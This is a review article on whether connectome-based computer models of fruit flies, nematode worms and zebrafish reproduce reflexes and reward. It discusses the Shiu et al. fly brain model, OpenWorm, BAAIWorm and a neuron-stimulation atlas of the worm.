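# Reproducing reflex and reward circuits in simulated flies and mammals

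## Reflex, reward and what a wiring diagram records

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and through how many synapses. Synapses are the contacts where one neuron acts on another. Researchers have completed connectomes of the adult fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (the insect counterpart of the spinal cord), and several groups now run them as computer models, some inside simulated bodies. Nobody has a comparable map of a mammal's brain, so models of mammalian brain tissue are built from small samples and statistical rules.

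How much of an animal these models reproduce is an open question. Reflexes and reward make good test cases because biologists already know many of the neurons behind both. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the jointed feeding organ under its head. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the fly's brain in which activity in the sugar-sensing neurons makes the proboscis motor neurons fire. If such a model were connected to a simulated proboscis and made it extend, the model would seem to have a feeding reflex in a qualified sense. So far, though, the sugar would not seem to reward anything. Both judgments depend on what "reflex" and "reward" mean and on what the wiring diagram contains.

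### Reflex

A reflex is a largely fixed response to a stimulus, produced by a short path from sensory to motor neurons. Proboscis extension is a good example. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. The path to MN9 from sugar-sensing neurons at the proboscis tip is short but indirect. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) counts 38 relay neurons between the two in the map of one female fly, and these supply 7.6% of MN9's input synapses.

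Hunger changes how readily a fly responds to sugar, and Shiu and colleagues say it acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few neurons just downstream of them. A model that has the wiring but no hunger is therefore like a fly with a fixed appetite, which the experimenter sets by choosing how strongly to activate the sensory neurons. A model of the brain alone also has no proboscis to move, so Shiu and colleagues had to assume that faster firing in MN9 means the fly is more likely to lift it.

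A simulation reproduces a reflex only if the movement is right, the signal takes the same route as in the animal, and the modeller has not hard-coded the response at any step.

### Three senses of reward

"Reward" is a less precise word, which can mean a teaching signal, a motivation or a pleasure. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* recounts how the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed separating these meanings in the late 1980s and early 1990s, as learning, "wanting" and "liking".

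A teaching signal changes synapses according to how good or bad an outcome was, and the chemical dopamine often carries it. Flies have more than one such signal for the same sugar. Huetteroth, Perisse and colleagues (2015), in *Sweet Taste and Nutrient Value Subdivide Rewarding Dopaminergic Neurons in Drosophila*, found that one set of dopamine neurons conveys the short-term reinforcing effect of sweetness, while long-term memory of the sugar's nutrient value depends on a different set.

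Motivation is what makes an animal go after something. Experimenters measure it by how hard an animal will work, or by how strongly a cue associated with food attracts it. *Measuring anhedonia* lists both measures among the standard tests in rodents.

Pleasure is the enjoyment itself. Rodents make characteristic faces when they taste something sweet, and researchers count these faces as "liking", with quotation marks to separate a measurable reaction, possibly an unconscious one, from liking as a person feels and reports it. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, describes the puzzle that an animal can "want" what it does not "like". *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* describes the same sweet-taste faces in decerebrate rats, whose forebrain no longer connects to the brainstem, and in anencephalic infants, who are born without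 most of the forebrain. The paper takes this as a sign that lower brain areas share in the experience of liking. One could just as well conclude that the face is close to a reflex and can occur with no experience at all, and the same may be true when a fly extends its proboscis.

The teaching signal is the only one of the three that a circuit model could show by itself. It consists of certain neurons firing and certain synapses changing as a result, and a modeller can check both. If the model also had an internal state that could rise and fall, such as hunger, and something to work for, it could show motivation in the behavioural sense. A model could also produce the reaction that researchers call "liking", but no record of its spikes would show whether anything in it felt pleasure.

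At its usual settings, the fly model fails even the easiest of these tests when given sugar. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) reports that sugar input activated none of the 307 PAM neurons, the dopamine neurons that signal reward in the fly. Christie and colleagues had reported that roughly 200 of them respond when synapses are made stronger, but at most 17 did when Asis repeated the protocol. The difference may be due to a setting that Christie and colleagues did not specify. Even if the neurons had responded, the standard model could not have learned from the signal, because its synapses never change and it treats dopamine as an ordinary fast excitatory transmitter, so modellers who want a teaching signal have to add one.

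### What a connectome contains

To make a connectome, technicians chemically fix a dead animal's brain, stain it with heavy metals, slice it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that these corrections took 33 person-years for the first version of FlyWire, the map of a female fly's brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

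Mineault describes the resulting wiring diagram as a large, mostly empty table of numbers. The entry in row *i* and column *j* gives the number of synapses from neuron *j* onto neuron *i*. Modellers then give each entry a sign, using a classifier that predicts each neuron's transmitter from images of its synapses. Shiu and colleagues treat a neuron as inhibitory if the classifier labels more than half of its output sites as GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise.

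The connectome gives each neuron's partners, synapse counts and predicted transmitter, and each of these carries some error. The Kenyon cells, which encode odours in the fly's learning centre, have about 37 outgoing links each in BANC, the map of a female fly that Minnick and colleagues used, against about 200 in an earlier map of another fly. The transmitter classifier also labels the APL neuron excitatory, although in the living fly it inhibits the Kenyon cells and keeps their activity sparse. The number of neurons in a model built from BANC depends on which cells the modeller keeps. Minnick and colleagues kept everything in the connection list, including some 6,400 cells with non-neuronal labels, and built a network of 172,433 units. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, kept only the 155,858 cells that had passed some proofreading.

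The omissions are more serious. "A wiring diagram is not a nervous system," Muñoz Arias writes, and the list of reasons is long:

- The strength of a synapse, and its delay. Modellers use the count of synapses as a stand-in for strength, although real strengths vary within one animal and between animals.
- The properties of each neuron, such as how much input it needs before it fires. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, points out that networks with identical wiring can behave differently if their cells differ.
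- Most gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons. Shiu and colleagues could not identify any in the FlyWire images.
- Neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how neurons and synapses respond when an animal is, say, hungry or aroused.
- Whatever the neurons were doing at the time. Dead tissue shows no activity.

In Shiu and colleagues' model, every neuron is silent until something drives it. Inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect, so any circuit that works by releasing a neuron from steady inhibition will fail in the model, even if the wiring diagram is perfect.

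### The model neuron

To run the table of connections, modellers need a rule for what each neuron does with its input. Most fly models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold. Two equations describe it:

τm dv/dt = v0 − v + g

τs dg/dt = −g

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, v0 is its resting value of −52 mV, and g is the synaptic input that has arrived and not yet faded. In the first equation, v drifts towards v0 + g with a time constant τm of 20 ms. In the second, g decays with a time constant τs of 5 ms. When a neuron that connects to this one fires, g changes 1.8 ms later by 0.275 mV for each synapse in the connection, rising if the sender is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. If v passes −45 mV, the neuron fires, v returns to rest and g to zero, and the neuron does not respond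 to any input for 2.2 ms.

Every neuron in the simulated brain has the same constants. Shiu and colleagues took all of them from earlier recordings and models except the 0.275 mV per synapse, the model's one free parameter. They chose that value so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second would bring MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. The model's feeding response is therefore mildly circular, because it helped set the parameter. The circularity is limited because a single number shared by every synapse cannot specify which of 127,400 neurons should respond to sugar.

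How much can one spike do? Suppose a neuron is at rest and a single incoming spike makes g jump by an amount G. Solving the two equations gives

v − v0 = G × τs/(τm − τs) × (e^(−t/τm) − e^(−t/τs))

which rises, peaks about 9 ms after the jump, and falls. The height of the peak is G × (τs/τm)^(τm/(τm − τs)). With the fly values this is G × (1/4)^(4/3), or about 0.158 G. Most of the jump never shows up in the voltage, because g fades four times faster than the membrane can follow it.

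The threshold lies 7 mV above rest, so G must reach about 44.4 mV, which takes 162 synapses at 0.275 mV per synapse. Minnick and colleagues likewise put the figure at roughly 160. In a connection of 100 synapses, one spike makes g jump by 27.5 mV, and the voltage climbs by 4.3 mV to about −47.7 mV, then sinks back without the target firing. Two such neurons spiking together would lift their target by 8.7 mV, which is enough, and so would two spikes from the same neuron if they came within about 16 ms of each other. In this model, whether a spike through a 100-synapse connection helps make the target fire therefore depends on what else arrives in the next few milliseconds.

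Weak connections matter for the same reason. A four-synapse connection changes its target's voltage by only 0.17 mV, and Asis dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses. Restoring them changed some of the conclusions about learning, because thousands of small voltage changes add up.

The synaptic weight depends on the map. Muñoz Arias ran the same equations on BANC and on MaleCNS, a map of a male fly with about three times as many synapses, and chose for each the largest weight that kept the network's response to sugar selective. This was 0.275 mV for BANC and 0.18 mV for MaleCNS. At the lower weight, a single spike has to arrive through 247 synapses to fire a resting neuron. The weight partly compensates for differences in how each map counts synapses, and it is hard to say how much of the remaining difference is biological.

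### Simulation and emulation

All this bears on whether such a model is a simulation or an emulation. As Zanichelli and colleagues define the terms, a simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but does not necessarily reproduce the internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a stated level of biophysical detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might write convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

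The distinction goes back to a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which arranged possible emulations by level of detail, from models of whole brain regions through networks of spiking neurons down to proteins and single molecules. Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the level at which it is compared with the brain. A line of code that reads "if sugar, extend proboscis" simulates the feeding reflex without emulating the fly at any level. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the signal passes through simulated versions of the fly's relay neurons, so the causes resemble the fly's at the level of which neurons excite which. The model doesn't include ion channels or hormones, so it can't be compared with the fly at those levels.

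Zanichelli and colleagues grade models along seven such dimensions. The fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues comes out very unevenly:

| Dimension | Most demanding grade | Fly brain model |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | complete, verified connectome | measured connectome with some errors |
| Coverage | roughly the whole body | roughly the whole brain |
| Cell types | diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | excitatory or inhibitory |
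| Plasticity | full, including growth and pruning | none |
| Neurons | several compartments per cell | a single point per cell |
| Neuromodulation | interacting systems with feedback | none |
| Time resolution | microseconds or faster | fine enough for spikes |

No model of any animal scores highly on every dimension Zanichelli and colleagues considered. They also define a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation", which a model could meet and still be inaccurate, because faithfulness is judged separately by how well the model's predictions match the living animal. Faithfulness is hard to check because no experiment has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any brain at once while resolving single spikes, and few datasets include both the wiring and the activity of the same individual. Mapping has advanced further than recording, and they expect the gap to persist in larger brains.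 They consider it a central, unresolved question which biological details a faithful emulation needs. A two-step feeding reflex may need rather few. It would be surprising if the same were true of reward, because much of reward depends on dopamine, hunger and changing synapses, all of which fall in the empty rows of the table.

### Rewired controls

A model might also produce the right behaviour simply because any network of that size, with that mix of excitation and inhibition, would pass activity from the sugar neurons to MN9. Modellers test this by shuffling the connections and running the model again. If the shuffled network also extends the proboscis, the measured wiring does not explain the behaviour. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights 100 times, MN9 fired in one of those runs, compared with every run using the real weights.

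The conclusions a modeller can draw depend on what the shuffle preserves. If it preserves only the network's size and density, outperforming the shuffled network shows only that the connectome is not random, which was already clear. Minnick and colleagues use a stricter version, in which each neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections, each outgoing connection keeps its sign and synapse count, and only the partners change. Muñoz Arias uses several shuffles of varying strictness, including one that swaps partners only within a cell type and one that keeps every connection but shuffles the synapse counts. The feeding response survived swaps within a type but almost vanished when the synapse counts were shuffled. So the reflex depends on which types of neuron connect and with what weights, and much less on which individual cells of each type are involved.

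Therianos applied a strict shuffle to the complete connectome of a fly larva, with a mixed result that is probably typical. The shuffle hardly changed how strongly the network responded overall, but it greatly changed where the activity went. With sparse input, activity stayed within a fifth of the neurons in the real network but spread to two thirds in the shuffled ones.

These controls have two weaknesses. Muñoz Arias ran five shuffled networks per grade and counted a result as dependent on the wiring if the real network fell outside their range. With six networks, the real one will be the highest or lowest by chance one time in three, so a single result of this kind is only weak evidence. The link to the body is a more serious problem. If the network affects behaviour only through one number, the control can show whether shuffling changes that number but can't test the circuit that produces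 it.

Controls that use the wrong wiring can fail completely when the network is trained, because a flexible enough learner can use almost any set of connections. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026) notes that a worm's connectome can make a simulated fly body walk realistically if the connections between the network and the body are learned. In a pilot experiment for *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), researchers trained networks built on the fly's compass circuit to hold a heading. After training, the most thoroughly shuffled wiring held it as well as the real wiring over 40 time steps.

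Even without a trained body, whether real wiring outperforms shuffled wiring can depend on properties that no connectome records. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) compared the two in a model of the fly's learning centre. When every type of Kenyon cell was equally excitable, the real wiring performed better under every test protocol. When the authors adjusted excitability so that the mix of active cells matched imaging data from flies, the shuffled networks performed slightly better. At those settings, the model with real wiring met the criterion for learning in only 1 of 120 parameter combinations, a failure the authors attribute to the model rather than to the fly's wiring.

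## The nematode worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, long before anyone had one for a fly. No one has yet emulated the worm's nervous system, which suggests that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to do so.

David Dalrymple, who ran a worm simulation project called Nemaload, put the chance of a complete functional simulation by 2020 at 99.8%, according to *Whole Brain Emulation*. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* recounts that he gave up the project in 2012. No model has since been accepted as an emulation of the worm.

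### The first connectome

John White and colleagues spent 15 years making the 1986 map. Their computer, which had 64 KB of memory, was not powerful enough, so they traced the neurons by hand in coloured ink on printed electron micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles. The map combines data from five animals, including a larva and a male. Researchers have since mapped about ten more brains, each from a single worm. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between hermaphrodites of the same age. The worm maps include gap junctions, though often incompletely.

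A worm model also needs a different kind of neuron from the fly models, because most worm neurons apparently do not spike. Their voltage changes smoothly and they pass on a graded signal, so the leaky integrate-and-fire rule does not suit them. A more realistic rule has to describe the ion channels in each cell's membrane. Experimenters usually measure these with a patch clamp, an electrode attached to a single neuron, and Asterisk puts the practical limit at about three neurons at once. Modellers have no such recordings for most of the worm's neurons and have to guess.

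### Touch withdrawal and food learning

A worm backs away when an experimenter strokes it near the head with an eyebrow hair, and crawls forward when the touch is near the tail. Six neurons sense such touches. *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* attributes the reversal to three of them, the ALM pair and AVM, and the forward escape to the PLM pair. The sixth, PVM, responds to touch, but the reflex works without it.

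The touch neurons contact a small set of command interneurons, which set the direction of movement. AVA, AVD and AVE drive the worm backward, and AVB and PVC drive it forward, through separate classes of motor neurons. Much of this short path runs through gap junctions. *Synaptic polarity of the interneuron circuit controlling C. elegans locomotion* argues that AVB excites the forward motor neurons mainly through gap junctions, because its chemical synapses onto those neurons are weak.

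Biologists worked out the circuit largely by disabling parts of it. In the 1980s, Martin Chalfie and colleagues killed neurons with a laser and watched which touches the worm then ignored. More recent experiments switch the neurons on and off with light. *Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks* describes worms with light-sensitive touch neurons. These worms reverse when light falls on the second quarter of the body, but the reversal is weaker if the command neurons are silenced at the same time. *CFI-1 functions unilaterally to restrict gap junction formation in C. elegans* reports that mutants with too many gap junctions between PVC and a neighbouring neuron responded normally to a touch at the front but poorly to one at the back. A good model should reproduce these impaired responses as well as the normal reflex.

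Worms also learn about food. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes an experiment in which worms spent five trials in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. Normal worms still favoured that arm after the food was gone, but *cat-2* mutants, which make very little dopamine, favoured it much less. Worms normally like the smell of isoamyl alcohol, but they come to like it less if they smell it while they have no food. This effect is also weaker in *cat-2* mutants, and giving them dopamine restores it.

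Learning in the worm depends on insulin and octopamine as well as dopamine. Cho, Brueggemann and colleagues (2016), in *Parallel encoding of sensory history and behavioral preference*, studied worms that learn to avoid an odour after smelling it while starved. This learning requires an insulin signal from the AIA interneurons, which helps to move an enzyme called EGL-4 into the nucleus of the AWC neurons that smell the odour. AIA has to be active during this kind of training, but not when the worm learns to associate an odour with food. Octopamine is involved in the effect of hunger on learning. An hour without food before training improves aversive learning, and *Hungry for Knowledge* reports that this benefit disappeared when researchers reduced one octopamine receptor only in the ASH sensory neurons.

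The worm has reward in the sense of a teaching signal, or more likely several, and its hunger changes how well these signals work. To reproduce this, a model would need connections or cells that change with experience, a hunger variable and at least three modulators.

### Simulated worms

An early simulated worm, from Hiroshima University in 2004, responded to pokes on its head and did little else. Its makers did not know the electrical properties of the neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that made the model respond as a real worm would. The result is weak evidence about the wiring because the model was trained to produce that response.

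Later models of the touch circuit have a subtler version of the same problem. *Neural Interactome* imitated a touch on the tail by injecting a constant 1.4 nanoamperes into the simulated PLM neurons, and the network produced rhythmic activity of the kind that accompanies forward crawling. But it also injected 2.3 nanoamperes into AVB, the command neuron for forward movement. In a living worm, the touch neurons have to recruit the command neurons themselves. *Dynamic Worm* (Kim and Shlizerman, 2018) attached a simulated nervous system to a body, which crawled coherently only when the researchers stimulated precise combinations of sensory neurons and interneurons. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* later added feedback from the body's posture, and its simulated worm moved forward or backward in response to stimulated neurons or external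 forces. These models come closest to a test of the touch reflex, but where the experimenter drives the interneurons directly, that stimulation replaces the most interesting step of the reflex.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, is the best-known attempt to simulate a whole worm. It connects a network based on the connectome to 95 muscles and a soft body of about 100,000 simulated particles. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (*OpenWorm*, 2018) explain that patch-clamp data existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so contributors were filling the gaps with related channels from other organisms. At that stage the team still set the neurons' voltage dynamics by hand. Signals passed from neurons to muscles but not back, so the simulated worm could crawl but could not sense anything. Sarma and colleagues called the level of detail "inadequate for biological research".

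The situation was similar eight years later. In its roadmap of February 2026, OpenWorm (2026) describes a model that has 302 identical neurons, with four types of ion channel borrowed from muscle models, and still has no sensory feedback. The standard run simulates 15 milliseconds. The project reports that the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of a real worm's. But a crawling worm takes a second or more per bending cycle, so it is hard to see how such a short run could test wave frequency. The software for automated comparisons was also broken when the roadmap came out.

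OpenWorm has not yet tested a reflex. In 2018 its next scientific goal was tap withdrawal, in which a worm backs away from a tap. This was still a proposal in the 2026 roadmap, with a target date of December 2026. To pass, the simulated worm must start to reverse within a second of a tap at the front, travel at least one body length, and go forward when touched at the back. None of the milestones on the way to a full 959-cell body tests associative learning.

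BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in December 2024, does have sensory feedback. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the concentration of food around the simulated worm drives its sensory neurons, the network drives 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes the concentration. The neurons are much more detailed than OpenWorm's, with many compartments per cell and 14 types of ion channel. The institute's summary gives 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues give 136 and list the full network as work still to do, so the lower figure is probably right.

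The team used measured data on the shapes of the neurons, the connectome and ion channels, along with patch-clamp recordings from five representative neurons and calcium imaging, which tracks activity through the calcium that enters active cells. They assigned properties to the remaining neurons by functional group. An optimiser then adjusted the strengths of the connections, without strictly tying each to its known transmitter, until the correlations between simulated neurons resembled those in the imaging data. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the simulated correlation for each pair of neurons was typically off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

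The simulated worm zigzagged towards food. It moved forward less well when the team removed its synapses or gap junctions, but losing connections would impair almost any tuned network. The team did not set out to model touch withdrawal, and *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025) criticises the model for not learning. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, which puts a worm connectome in a simulated fly body, described worm modelling in general as "largely unsatisfying".

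### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Modellers fit the connections because hardly anyone had measured their effects. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these effects directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a focused pulse of light, glow when active and carry coloured labels that identify each cell. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded.

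Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to count as functionally connected to the first, whatever route the signal took. Many of the other pairs passed neither the test for a connection nor the test for its absence, so the remaining 94% cannot all be counted as unconnected. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is hard to detect in a neuron that is already silent.

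The wiring diagram predicted these responses badly. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely than others to be functionally connected, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs were not. Randi and colleagues also built a simulation from the connectome, inferring the signs of the synapses from gene expression, and compared its responses with the measured ones. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured responses. But over all pairs the fit had an R² below zero, which means the simulation's predictions were worse than predicting the average response for every pair.

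To test whether the simulation had the wrong connection strengths and signs, Randi and colleagues used an optimiser to fit them to the measured responses, allowing only connections in the connectome. The fit improved but was still poor, so the anatomical routes were not enough to explain the responses. This is a bad sign for models like BAAIWorm, even if they reproduce the correlations between neurons, because a network can do that without passing signals along the routes that a worm uses.

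### Signals outside synapses

Some of the missing signals do not use synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with a matching receptor. An electron microscope cannot show which cells signal to which in this way, because the cells need not touch. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them, and biochemists have so far identified 461 matching neuropeptide-receptor pairs.

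Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms without UNC-31, a protein involved in releasing neuropeptides. These worms had proportionally fewer functional connections, and the connectome predicted their responses somewhat better, though still poorly. The clearest case is the neuron RID, which makes few, weak synapses. Stimulating it strongly activated three types of neuron that the anatomical model predicted would not respond, and those responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID produces.

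A search of the whole atlas found 53 pairs of neurons with a functional connection in normal worms and none in the mutants. Signals between these neurons were about as fast as those between other connected pairs, and some took less than a second, although neuroscientists usually think of neuropeptides as slow modulators. The mutation also disrupts the release of monoamines such as dopamine, so neuropeptides may not account for every pair.

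In the touch reflex circuit, stimulating AVE excited AVA, as the wiring predicts. Both are command neurons for backward movement. But AVD, which belongs to the same group, appears often among the 53 pairs. The atlas also does not cover the start of the reflex, because Randi and colleagues recorded only in the head and the touch neurons have their cell bodies further back. The strain they used crawls at a fifth of the usual speed or less when free to move.

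Even so, a simulation based on the measured responses predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than one based on the connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides. OpenWorm plans to add 31,479 peptide interactions after giving its neurons distinct properties.

### Plans to measure the whole worm

Several groups now want to extend this approach to every neuron. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, object that the existing datasets are too small and combine wiring, molecules and activity from different worms. They propose stimulating neurons singly and in groups while recording all the others, then mapping the same animal's wiring and molecules with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its fine structure. The measured input-output functions would become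 the parts of a simulation. Researchers could test it by removing the same ion channel from the model and from a living worm, then comparing the two.

That is a much better test than whether a simulated worm crawls convincingly, but it needs a great deal of data. Stimulating one neuron at a time will not be enough, because two inputs together may have an effect that neither has alone. Stimulating each of the 45,451 possible pairs of neurons once would take about 380 hours at Randi and colleagues' pace, and responses vary so much that each pair would need more than one trial. A 2023 proposal by Haspel and colleagues assumed thousands of hours of experiments.

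Recording without stimulation is easier but also requires many animals. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolated from how much additional data improved the predictions, and estimate that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. Asterisk also proposes collecting data from thousands of worms and using machine learning to derive equations for every neuron and connection.

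In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* suggested that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years. The tools have improved since 2011, but forecasts about the worm have a poor record, and the large dataset these plans depend on does not yet exist.

A larval zebrafish could be used instead of the worm. It has about 100,000 neurons, which spike as a mammal's do, and its brain is transparent enough that researchers have recorded activity across roughly 80% of it, compared with about half of the worm's nervous system. The worm's wiring is better known, however. Several teams have imaged a whole larval zebrafish brain finely enough to see synapses, but they are still tracing and correcting the wiring. Models of the fish have therefore relied more on recorded activity. Some models with simulated bodies already reproduce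 the optomotor response, a reflex in which the fish swims along with a moving scene. An early model based on partial wiring predicted the activity of the neurons that hold the eyes in position. Most of the recordings use calcium imaging, typically at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to detect individual spikes.

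## The fly brain model of feeding and grooming

The fly's wiring diagram has so far been a better guide to reflexes than the worm's. The main evidence is a model of the whole fly brain that Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, the first such model to produce a strong result on reflexes. It traces two reflexes, proboscis extension and antennal grooming, from the sensory neurons to the neurons that command the movement. The team checked many of the model's predictions in living flies.

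### Building and running the model

The wiring comes from FlyWire, the connectome of one adult female fly's brain. The version published in October 2024 has 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues used an earlier release with 127,400 neurons. The map ends at the neck, so it cuts off the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord.

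All the neurons follow the same leaky integrate-and-fire equations. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. About 55% of the neurons in FlyWire appear to use acetylcholine, which is excitatory, while 24% use glutamate and 14% use GABA. The other 7% release dopamine, octopamine or serotonin, which the model treats simply as excitatory. The modellers tuned only one parameter, the strength per synapse, so that sugar input drives the proboscis motor neuron MN9. Mineault calls such models "YOLO sims" because they skip the usual fitting.

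To run an experiment, the modeller picks some neurons, makes them fire at random moments at a chosen average rate, and counts the spikes in all the others over one simulated second. Shiu and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times, and each run took about five minutes. They could also silence a neuron by removing its output. They mostly looked at whether a firing rate rose or fell between conditions, because they did not expect the exact rates to be accurate.

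### From sugar to the proboscis

The fly has 16 proboscis motor neurons. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made several of them fire, including MN6, MN8, MN9 and MN11. Earlier experiments had shown that MN9 and MN11 respond to sugar in living flies. Sugar on one side of the model's proboscis activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits how a fly curves its proboscis towards food. This difference between the sides must come from the wiring, because tuning the strength of all synapses together could hardly have produced it.

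In the model, the response to sugar stays within a small part of the brain. When the sugar neurons fired at 10 spikes per second, 45 neurons responded, and at 200 spikes per second, 455 did. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a rerun of the experiment on chips designed for spiking networks, with about 20 sugar neurons firing at 150 spikes per second. Activity again stayed within a few hundred neurons.

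To find out which of these neurons matter for feeding, Shiu and colleagues took the 200 that responded most strongly to the sugar input and activated each one alone. They then turned the sugar input back on and silenced each in turn. They found 47 neurons that could make MN9 fire on their own. For 14 of these, silencing the neuron cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth at one or more levels of sugar input. The cuts were generally largest when the input was weak, which suggests that a strong signal reaches MN9 by several routes, so losing one has little effect.

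Earlier work in living flies had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and trigger proboscis extension. All ten responded in the model, and eight of them could activate MN9. Flies need five of the ten to start feeding on sugar, and the model identified three of those five.

Phantom and Usnea are the two types that failed to drive MN9 in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which in turn inhibits Roundup, one of the last neurons before MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in a living fly Phantom works by releasing Roundup from this inhibition. In the model Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. Usnea may signal with neuropeptides, which the model lacks. When the researchers reduced an enzyme that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies behaved much as they did with Usnea silenced.

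### Bitter and water

Flies refuse sugar that also tastes bitter. In the model, adding bitter input to sugar input reduced firing in MN6 and MN9. The inhibition acted on the neurons just before the motor neurons, where earlier recordings from flies had also found it.

A better test involved taste neurons that carry a receptor called Ir94e. They respond to low concentrations of salt, among other things, and biologists thought they attracted flies to it. Nobody knew whether they affected proboscis extension. The model predicted that they would inhibit it, but that even a strong Ir94e signal would not block the response to strong sugar, as a strong bitter signal would. The researchers bred flies whose bitter or Ir94e neurons fire under red light and offered them sugar water. Activating either kind of neuron reduced extension to a weak solution, but only activating the bitter neurons stopped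 it for a solution 20 times stronger.

This success depends on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory in the model, neither bitter nor Ir94e neurons inhibited MN9. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in a fly, and nobody can yet predict which it does at each connection across the brain.

The water and sugar pathways shared many neurons in the model. When each input was strong enough to make MN9 fire 40 times a second, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common. Sugar and bitter shared only two neurons. The model also predicted that sugar and water together would drive MN9 more strongly than either alone. This suggested that sugar neurons might help a fly respond to plain water, and silencing them made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to it.

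The researchers then used green light to silence individual cell types in thirsty flies. The model had predicted that six of these types were needed for the response to water, and five were. It had also predicted that five other types were not needed, and silencing four of them had no effect, with Usnea again the exception.

### Grooming the antennae

Grooming was a more independent test of the model, because Shiu and colleagues had tuned its synapses to feeding. When something moves a fly's antenna, sensory neurons in the Johnston's organ respond, and the fly sweeps its forelegs over the antenna. Hampel, Franconville and colleagues (2015), in *A neural command circuit for grooming movement control*, had already worked out much of the circuit in living flies. The sensory neurons excite two kinds of brain interneuron, aBN1 and aBN2, which excite the descending neurons aDN1 and aDN2. Activating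 any of these four kinds makes a fly groom its antennae.

Shiu and colleagues activated 147 Johnston's organ neurons in the model, and all four kinds fired. They then activated the 300 strongest responders one at a time. Apart from aDN1 itself, only four could make aDN1 fire. Two of these, aBN1 and aDN2, had a strong effect and belong to the known circuit, while the other two had very little effect. Silencing aBN1, aDN2 or a descending neuron related to aBN2 reduced aDN1's firing by more than a fifth. The model matches the known circuit well but not completely, since the aBN2 neurons trigger grooming in a fly but do not strongly drive aDN1 in the model.

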